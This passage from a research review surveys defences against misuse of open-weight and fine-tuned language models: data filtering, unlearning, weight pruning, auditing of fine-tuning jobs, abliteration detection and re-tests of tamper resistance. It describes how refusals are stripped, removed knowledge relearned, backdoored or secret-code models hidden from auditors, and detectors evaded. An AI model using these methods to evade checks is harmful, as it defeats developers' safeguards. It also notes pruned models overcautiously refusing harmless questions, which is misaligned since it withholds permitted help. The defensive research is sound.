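where D is the full training data and F is the part to forget. A model trained on filtered data is therefore the target that unlearning tries to reach. A method that deliberately keeps abilities the model owes to F may be useful, but by this definition it is editing or suppression. Filtering reaches the target directly, though the developer has to choose F before training and pay for a new training run if a dangerous ability turns up later.

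Some developers already filter training data for safety. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, filtered out cyberattack material for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by a third, measured relative to guessing, while preserving useful abilities.

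To find out how well such a gap in knowledge withstands fine-tuning, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the kind of biology knowledge that the WMDP questions test. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list flags suspicious documents. A language model drew up the list from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of the terms to need a further check.
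2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those that contain the unwanted knowledge. A reminder to cover your cough can mention pathogens and still pass.

The stronger of two versions of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pre-training set. Running the full filter took less than 1% of the training compute, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The filtered models scored at chance level when they had to complete statements without seeing a list of options.

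The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the subject the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training withstood. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when they relate to a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data is thus unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, at least if the data is unrelated to biology.

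The protection is small relative to the training needed to build a model, since the 300 million tokens equal about 0.05% of the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the 10,000 steps as roughly what full recovery takes and estimates that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, but the easier the data is to find, the smaller that obstacle becomes. A later theoretical argument also challenges the result, as the section on mathematical guarantees explains.

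A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. On 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This is a serious gap for models that can search the web.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which need no special facts.

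### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a page because of one dangerous paragraph or keep both. Even short passages matter, since an earlier model, GPT-2, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

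Rathi and Radford tested two versions of their method. In loss masking, the medical words stay in the documents, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never reach the model. To find the words, the researchers labelled a sample of documents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features people can interpret. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the full dataset.

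The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical examinations, and one, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria. Their scores held up in other sciences but slipped slightly in biology.

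Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered baseline. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model edited with RMU. The ratio was 3 with loss masking and only 1.5 with document filtering. The document-filtering result is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. However, the two studies covered different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced the two kinds of error. How well filtering withstands fine-tuning may depend heavily on how much relevant text it misses.

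Filtering a subject out of the training data could leave a model unable to recognize which questions to refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it would struggle to refuse questions about one filtered subject while answering questions about another. Consistent with this, classifiers applied to its activations were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

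### Viral proteins: selective but cheap to restore

Filtering is a natural fit for specialised biological models because developers usually publish their weights. A protein language model reads chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words, and learns by filling in hidden amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared an unfiltered dataset with four filtered ones. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

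Filtering was highly selective. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ordering. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were left out of training. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8% of the dataset against 0.11%), but at 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

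The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. At the largest model size, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the increase in loss on viral proteins, while for some other families the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more ability to remove. A filter can evidently look effective on average while having little effect on a virus that concerns biosecurity experts.

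Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance almost entirely. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $47 to $79 of rented computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training that model originally took about 5,700 × 10¹⁸ operations, so recovery took less than half a percent as much computing. Even though recovery costs less than $80, filtering automatically passes the less demanding reading of DeepMind's standard, because fine-tuning on the missing proteins is how anyone would teach them to a general model.

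Recovery took more compute as models grew, by more than their size alone would explain, so the compute required might become a real obstacle for much larger models. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where larger models relearned from a smaller share of their original training.

Even fine-tuning on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, restored some of the filtered model's ability. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a difference remained. Legitimate users can therefore teach a filtered model about viruses through ordinary fine-tuning, without triggering a mechanism that ruins it. Because the ability can be restored this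 way, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data, though most of the relevant protein data is already public.

### Editing a finished model

Unlearning would let a developer act after a test has revealed a dangerous ability, without training a new model. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations in the model's layers. In simplified form it minimises

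$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h(x_{forget})-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_{retain})-h_0(x_{retain})\rVert^2$$

Here h is the activation in the edited model, h₀ is the activation in the original, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. The first term pushes the activations on unwanted text towards a meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on other text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

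Fine-tuning can quickly reverse RMU and similar methods. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), 100 steps of LoRA training on 100 examples raised hazardous biology scores again under the older methods tested, though the paper's own method slowed the recovery. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises a more basic doubt, that the same knowledge often serves both harmless and harmful purposes, so no edit can reliably remove the harmful uses and keep the harmless ones.

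Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, studied that problem using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. They tried to remove facts about geography and film directors, and the skill of programming in Perl, from public models with up to 8 billion parameters. With stand-ins, nobody has to train a model on weapons material, and a program can check each answer. No method they tried satisfied both inequalities in the opening section, as success required.

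### Facts that survive in another format

The first failure was that models stopped giving an answer but still recognised it. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone stripped out the refusal. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as the capital of Canada. A much smaller model then proposed candidates (Toronto, Vancouver, Ottawa), and the protected model judged each one with a yes or no. The same split appeared in two other experiments:

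| Removal method | Format in which removal seemed to work | Format in which the fact survived |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse and mislead, geography | Direct questions: refused all 159 | Judging candidates: 90.8% correct |
| RMU on a late layer, geography | Ranking possible completions: 47–60% correct | Judging candidates: 100% correct |
| Hiding the refusal direction, film directors, after abliteration | Writing the answer: 0–46% correct | Ranking four names: 94–99% correct |

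The 90.8% counts only questions for which the true answer was among the candidates. The untouched model scored 96.2% on those questions. Over all 159 questions, the protected models did no better than picking the small model's most frequent answer, so an attacker would have gained nothing in this case. The finding does show that knowledge remains in the weights, so a developer who tests only direct questions could declare a fact gone when it is not.

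The film experiment has another weakness as evidence because Proud and Fram selected attacks that kept recognition high and measured writing and ranking on different questions. It still shows that a model can lose the ability to state a fact without losing the fact itself.

Another experiment tested whether refusal becomes harder to remove if the model is trained while its refusal direction is suppressed. After abliteration, models trained this way still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the time, while ordinarily trained models never refused. Fine-tuning removed refusal from both kinds of model within eight steps, the smallest number tested, so the training gave no visible protection against that attack.

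### A skill that collapses all at once

A programming skill is harder to remove cleanly than a fact, because Perl has much in common with Python and the command language Bash. Proud and Fram therefore checked whether removing Perl had damaged the model's ability in either language. They measured its Perl ability by running the programs it wrote, since an edited model can write plausible code that doesn't work.

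Applying RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B reduced the share of Perl problems solved slowly at first, from 0.939, but between steps 367 and 373 the share dropped from 0.455 to 0.114. This leaves a developer very little room to stop after the model has lost Perl but before its Bash suffers. The probability the model gave to correct answers was not much help in deciding when to stop, because the same probability went with quite different amounts of working code. In five later runs, the stopping point had to be chosen during training, and three damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target. Another five runs added Bash to the protected material, and all five still damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target.

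Editing a single layer made performance decline more gradually, and in all five such runs Proud and Fram could find, in hindsight, a point where the model had lost a little over half of its Perl performance but kept the neighbouring skills intact. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of each model's lost performance. The easily broken locks in the password experiments behaved in much the same way, so the single-layer edit may also have hidden the skill instead of deleting it.

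Proud and Fram also tested four methods that try to locate the knowledge and edit only that part. None clearly beat untargeted editing. Models edited with one of these methods resisted relearning, but so did several models in which the team had edited randomly chosen features. The team plans to try routing a subject into removable parts during pre-training, the approach used for the modular models in the previous section.

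### Changes that disappear in rounding

Training programs usually store weights at 32-bit precision, while developers release them in a 16-bit format called bf16. Rounding to bf16 erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. For example, neighbouring bf16 values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.00001 but not one of 0.0001.

Measuring a model before it is rounded to 16 bits can make both removals and attacks look stronger than they are in the saved copy. In early runs with two other unlearning methods, the drop in the probability of correct Perl answers was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than during training. After the gentlest eight-example attack on a model without Perl, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared in 16 bits. Almost all of it remained when the attack used ten times the learning rate, so rounding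 can't be relied on as a defence.

The tamper-reporting models print a disclosure note when an edit suppresses refusal. Proud and Fram ran eight fine-tunes that removed refusal from these models, then rounded the resulting weights. Rounding erased 37% to 41% of the individual weight changes, but the number of compliant answers out of 200 shifted by no more than eight. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and a tester needs to run the version that people will use. The experiment measured only compliance, so it doesn't show how often the disclosure note would survive an attacker who tried to remove it. The note is also useful only if someone other than the attacker reads it.

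The failures are strong evidence against relying on current unlearning methods for open-weight models. But the experiments used small models and harmless subjects, and several were exploratory, so they don't show whether dangerous biology is as entangled with ordinary biology as Perl is with Bash.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

A study from April 2026 had more success with a different target. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights a model uses to comply with harmful requests and set them to zero, which is known as pruning. They scored each weight w by

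$$I(w)=w\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where ℒ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes that loss by roughly −I(w). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1, which means the weight helps to produce the answer. The team took the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for general instructions, and pruned the rest. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

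They then fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, one of the benign datasets that had weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments. The StrongREJECT score rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request:

| Model | Unpruned, after benign fine-tuning | Pruned, after benign fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
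| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

The benefit was weakest on the largest model. Pruning the weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, but they became too cautious. Their instruction-following scores fell, and they refused more harmless questions about financial advice. This caution affects every user from the start, unlike a false trigger in a conditional safeguard.

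These results seem to contradict Proud and Fram's because the two teams were removing different things. Proud and Fram tried to delete facts and a skill, which share weights with similar facts and skills. Orgad and colleagues left the knowledge in place and disrupted the model's ability to turn it into a harmful answer. Their control experiment supports this explanation, since the same method could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities. The separation they found for harmful answers was also stronger in models with safety training than in their counterparts without it, so it may come partly from teaching models to refuse.

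Fine-tuning shows the same difference. Dolly contains no harmful answers, so it provides little training signal for a pruned model to relearn what it lost. When the team instead fine-tuned on 30 harmful examples, harmful answers largely returned, although some had the form of a dangerous answer without usable content. Fine-tuning on eight examples had a similar effect for Perl, so neither edit made the underlying ability unrecoverable.

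Orgad and colleagues say their work offers insight into how models are organised but is not yet a deployable defence. If it became one, it would most plausibly be used in a fine-tuning service, where the provider could prune a model before customers train it on benign data. A publisher of open weights would have to assume that somebody will supply the 30 harmful examples.

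## Experiments in telling harmful fine-tuning from benign

A provider that prunes a model before customers train it still has to decide which training jobs to accept. Tests of safeguards such as SEAM and Gradient Immunity could check for false triggers because they used datasets already known to be harmful or benign. Customers don't label their uploads this way, so a fine-tuning service has to determine which are harmful.

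### Why the line is hard to draw

A dataset doesn't show what its uploader intends. A security company that teaches staff to spot phishing and a criminal who sends it could both upload the same convincing emails. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) also showed on OpenAI's service that harmless-looking data can get past checks on the dataset.

The finished model doesn't reveal the customer's intent either, because benign training can also weaken refusals, by an amount that depends on the dataset. In the main part of their study of 138 fine-tuned models, Cao and colleagues trained seven chat models with LoRA on five benign datasets, three times each. The table shows how many runs crossed their ten-point threshold for weakened refusals.

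| Benign dataset | Runs that weakened refusals, out of 21 | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 | A few points at most, but 23 to 35 in OLMo-2-13B |
| MedQA (medical examination questions) | 0 | A few points at most |

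Retraining all the weights did more damage than LoRA. In 18 such runs on the three instruction datasets, the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Even with LoRA, one version of Ministral-8B complied with 92%, up from 24% before training. A provider that looked only at this model's behaviour could easily mistake a benign customer for an attacker.

Cao and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their probe still recognised harmful requests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At the last word of the request, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including the Ministral model. It was this high partly because the harmful and harmless requests in the test set came from different sources. With requests from new sources, the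 AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 even before fine-tuning, and between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to sound dangerous.

The ability to recognize harmful requests also survives harmful fine-tuning, at least partly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a fixed probe to six models after harmful fine-tuning on a small number of examples. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.995, but its accuracy at the original cut-off was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. Versions of the models without safety training separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well, so the ability seems to come from pre-training. Because it persists after both benign and harmful fine-tuning, a provider can't use its presence to tell which has taken place.

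The probe is more informative just before the answer begins, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks as refusals weaken. A provider could use the size of this gap to rank fine-tuned versions of one model without generating any answers. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, about half of the gap had disappeared after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. But the same remaining share of the gap can indicate different degrees of weakening in different models. Some Gemma versions whose refusals had barely weakened kept only 42% to 50% of the gap, while versions of Qwen3-32B with clearly weakened refusals kept 57% to 76%. The measure also shows only how far refusals have weakened, which can happen with or without bad intent.

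### An agent that audits the whole job

Besides the trained model's internal state, a provider can examine the dataset and the model's behaviour. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined these last two. Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools that let it

- read individual training examples, or summaries of the whole dataset;
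- put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned one;
- run a test of 330 harmful requests, either as they stand or adapted to the format of the training data;
- write and run short programs.

The agent decides which tools to use and in what order. After about 20 steps it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which to act.

The team tested the agent on eight harmful models, each made with a different published attack on OpenAI's service, and five benign ones. Some of the harmful models misbehaved only in response to a trigger, and others gave harmful answers only in a secret code. The benign models were fine-tuned on Alpaca (a set of helpful chatbot answers), questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure programs written for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, over 1,400 audits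 in total. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that led to a flag, depending on how many false positives (flags on benign models) the provider accepts.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
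| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Training data, questions, adapted test, summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Testing the models' behaviour without seeing the training data was unreliable, because many of the harmful models gave safe answers to ordinary harmful requests. The agent had to learn from the training examples how to phrase requests that would draw out harmful answers. In one audit, it worked out a secret code from three examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a dangerous question. Only the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. With all its tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to them.

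More tools also led to higher scores for some benign models, which is why the full set did so badly when the provider accepted no false positives. Some of the high scores were understandable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were often incoherent, and the agent took the protein data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues concede that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for biased content by comparing a fine-tuned model's outputs with the original's over a list of tasks, has a similar weakness, since it can flag words that the model picked up from ordinary training.

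### Why most flags would be wrong

A detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false positives sounds useful, but its value depends on how rare harmful jobs are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are harmful. The agent would catch about 56 of the 100 and also flag 1% of the 99,900 benign jobs, which is 999. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{100\times0.562}{100\times0.562+99{,}900\times0.01}\approx\frac{56}{1{,}055}\approx5.3\%$$

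or about one in 19. If the provider lowered the cut-off and accepted 5% false positives, it would catch only four more harmful jobs and flag 4,995 benign ones, so about one flag in 84 would be correct.

A second check would make the flags much more accurate, and it would only need to cover the 1,055 flagged jobs. If human reviewers confirmed 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly confirmed 5% of the benign ones, about 51 harmful and 50 benign jobs would remain, so about half of the final flags would be correct. The 44 harmful jobs that the agent missed would still go through because nobody would review them.

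This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If they did, running the agent again on the flagged jobs would leave about 32 harmful jobs and 10 benign ones, and three flags in four would be correct. But a repeat audit would probably flag the same Kashmiri texts or insecure programs. If it made all the same mistakes, the 999 false flags would remain. A useful second check therefore needs different evidence, such as the customer's identity or an explanation of what the data is for.

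Egler and colleagues combined repeated audits by having a "super-agent" read the reports of ten audits and then do its own investigation of the fine-tuning job. Using only the training data and questions to the models, it caught 49.4% of harmful models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so ten or more audits would be affordable for many jobs.

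The false-positive rates are much less certain than the detection rates. The 1% comes from one false positive in 100 audits, which covered only five benign models. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Zero false positives in 100 audits would still be compatible with a rate of about 3%, or some 3,000 false flags in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a provider would need about 3,000 audits of different benign jobs with no false flags. The auditor and the models it audited are also old now. A newer auditor might find more, but it would face newer attacks.

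### CANARY: a shift in the hidden states

A detector that looks inside the model doesn't need to guess which question will bring out bad behaviour. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares the hidden states (internal activations) of the original and fine-tuned models as they read the same 10 to 30 prompts. Nobody has to label the prompts, and the models don't have to write anything. The score for a prompt x is

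$$S(x)=\big\lVert\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(h_{tuned}(x)-h_{base}(x)))\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here h is the activation at the last word of the prompt in one of the middle layers. Enc, the first half of a sparse autoencoder, splits the difference between the two models' activations into features. The mask removes features that mostly reflect style and formatting, and Dec turns the rest back into a vector. A large average score means fine-tuning has changed more than the model's style. The auditor compares this average with the scores of fine-tuned models known to be clean.

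In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every level. A rival method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' outputs found no harmful answers until the harmful share reached 7.5%.

Parekh ran two controls to test whether CANARY responds to any unusual training data. One replaced the harmful advice with data that gave the model a benign legal persona, and the other used random text. In both, the AUROC was about 0.5, so CANARY did no better than chance at separating these models from clean ones. This is good evidence that strange data alone doesn't trigger the detector. But the persona data and random text were added at the same low rates as the harmful advice. The controls don't cover training a model entirely on a new subject, which many real customers do and which could shift its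 hidden states much further.

Harmful and benign training were harder to tell apart in the other tests. At 5% harmful data, the AUROC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose scores varied widely even after clean training. With a small LoRA adapter on the Qwen model, it was between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that such an adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can train in. However, Cao and colleagues badly weakened refusals with LoRA, although their adapters had a higher rank. All four of Parekh's models had about two billion parameters or fewer, and the harmful data was always medical advice.

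The suggested alarm level is two standard deviations above the average clean score, which should flag fewer than 2.5% of clean models if the scores follow a bell curve. At 2.5%, a detector that caught all 100 harmful jobs in the earlier example would also flag about 2,500 benign ones, so about one flag in 26 would be correct.

### Reading the training aim from the weights

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, rebuilt CANARY from its description and tested it on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73. Parekh had released no code, so the rebuilt version may have differed from the original. The test also used LoRA, on which CANARY was already weaker.

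The team's own method, TRACE, doesn't run the model at all. It looks at the change in the weights, ΔW, and asks how closely it resembles changes from training with a known aim. The auditor first trains reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do benign tasks. If μ_C is the average change from harmful training and μ_N the average from the other two kinds, the auditor finds the non-negative numbers γ that best fit

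$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

If the best fit is γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9, for example, the harmfulness score s_H is 0.25.

The most useful experiment separates harmful subjects from harmful aims. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse more reliably might upload a file of dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same requests in the same order, changing only whether the answers to harmful requests complied or refused. TRACE distinguished the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.988. It also worked when only 5% of the data was harmful, and its scores still rose with the proportion of harmful data in datasets of 10,000 varied examples.

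On models with a hidden trigger, TRACE's AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing. Adding reference models with the same kind of trigger raised it to 0.72. Across all the models, TRACE's score rose with the share of successful jailbreaks, but among models with the same training aim and amount of training, the relationship was much weaker, and for Mistral it was slightly negative. TRACE could therefore correctly clear a customer whose harmless data had produced a model that complies with harmful requests, so clearing the customer would not be a reason to release the model.

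### Recognising abliterated models

A website that hosts open-weight models has no training data to inspect, and the uploader may have changed the weights without any training. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) looks for abliteration by using two signals to compare an uploaded model with a trusted copy of the original.

The refusal gap measures how much further harmful prompts push the activations along the refusal direction than harmless prompts do. Hurtado divides the gap in the uploaded model by the gap in the original, so the ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 if someone has removed it. The other signal measures how concentrated the change in the weights is. A matrix of changes can be written as a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, and the signal is the share that belongs to the strongest:

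$$E_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The share is 9/11, or 0.82, for strengths of 3, 1 and 1, and 0.1 for ten equal strengths. Abliteration suppresses one or a few directions, so it tends to leave a concentrated change. The audit puts both signals on a common scale and adds them.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models that had lost their refusals and 37 with benign edits. The AUROC was 0.95 for the combined score, 0.84 for the refusal gap and 0.90 for the weight signal. At the chosen cut-off, the audit caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37. When Hurtado set the cut-off without using the model family under test, the audit caught 90% of the models that had lost their refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of those with benign edits.

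The signals make up for each other's weaknesses. The refusal gap follows a single direction, so it misses some edits that remove refusal along several. The weight signal detects those edits but also responds to concentrated changes made for other reasons. The audit wrongly flagged two of nine merges, which combine the weights of several models, and three of 26 ordinary fine-tuned models. Hurtado concludes that merges are the main source of confusion, but with such small numbers the difference in rates could be due to chance.

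Models trained to refuse more firmly may be a worse problem. In one such model, the weight signal reached its maximum of 1.0, as it does after abliteration. The 37 benign models included no such models, so the true false positive rate could be higher on a site where people also share safety improvements. Hurtado also excluded 14 models that still refused despite their labels, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

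The audit works only if the original model it uses for comparison is authentic. An uploader who can choose that model can defeat both signals without any training by supplying a false one, so Hurtado recommends that sites accept only publisher-verified copies of the original. Someone who knows how the audit works can also train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with one small model, which then gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Because of these weaknesses, Hurtado proposes that a flag should lead to a manual review and that an unflagged model shouldn't be assumed safe.

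### Limiting what the model learns

If most flags are false, a provider may prefer a method that doesn't require accepting or rejecting a whole fine-tuning job. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dual-Reference SFT, which lets training go ahead but reduces how much the model learns from each token that looks harmful. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, in which a model learns from example answers.

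The method relies on two fixed reference models. One is the original, safety-trained model, and the other is a copy that the provider has deliberately fine-tuned on harmful data. The two give similar probabilities to ordinary text, but the harmful copy finds harmful text much more likely. Let p be the probability that the safe model gives to the next token in a training answer, and n the probability from the harmful model. With the settings that An and colleagues chose, their rule amounts to ordinary fine-tuning in which each token's gradient is multiplied by approximately

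$$w=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2p}{p+n}\right)$$

If both models give a token a probability of 0.30, w is 1 and the customer's model learns it as usual. If the safe model gives 0.01 and the harmful one 0.49, w is 0.04, so the token has 4% of its normal effect.

The team compared Dual-Reference SFT with ordinary fine-tuning on two harmful datasets and on a benign task, summarising conversations. Each cell lists the figure for ordinary fine-tuning first, then the one for Dual-Reference SFT.

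| Model | Harmful answers, first harmful dataset | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers after benign task | Score on benign task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% → 2.1% | 62.5% → 14.3% | 22.1% → 2.1% | 51.6 → 50.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% → 3.9% | 64.5% → 8.8% | 24.8% → 13.6% | 50.7 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% → 1.8% | 63.6% → 17.0% | 20.5% → 14.2% | 52.4 → 49.4 |

The method also protected refusals during the benign task, where there was no attacker to detect. This is its main advantage over an audit, since the provider doesn't need to determine what the customer intended. It lowered performance on the task by between one and three points.

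Results varied much more when harmful and useful text appeared in the same training example. With mathematics as the useful part, harmful answers from Llama-2 fell from 42.2% to 1.3%. With conversation summaries, Gemma still gave harmful answers 75.4% of the time, compared with 90.0% under ordinary fine-tuning.

The protection can cover only the kinds of harm that the harmful model has learned. For other kinds, the harmful and safe models give the text similar probabilities, so the customer's model learns it almost normally. The protection could also interfere with legitimate training. A hospital's notes on overdoses might contain sentences to which the harmful model gives a much higher probability than the safe one does, and the customer's model would then learn them poorly without anyone being warned. An and colleagues tested mathematics and everyday conversations, so it is unknown how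 often this would happen with sensitive but legitimate data.

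## Independent re-tests of resistance to removal

Auditing agents and Dual-Reference SFT need a provider who controls the training. A published model has no such provider, so the safeguards in its weights must withstand attackers who choose their own settings. From late 2024 onwards, other research teams tested this by downloading or rebuilding the protected models and attacking them again.

The turning point was a re-test of RepNoise and TAR by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team was not hostile to such defences, since one member, Peter Henderson, had proposed self-destructing models in 2022. They mostly used attacks that each defence was claimed to withstand. They compared a fair claim of durability to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, where "TL-15" means the safe holds for 15 minutes against an expert with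 common tools.

### Small changes that reversed the results

The RepNoise developers' test program presented the training examples in a fixed order, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, and did the same with three attacks from the TAR paper. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, but other runs of the same attacks did far more damage. The team then varied other details:

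| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biology model) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one | The worst run of each attack restored over 60% accuracy on hazardous questions; the developers had reported about 45% at most |
| Training software | Attacks succeeded more consistently | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
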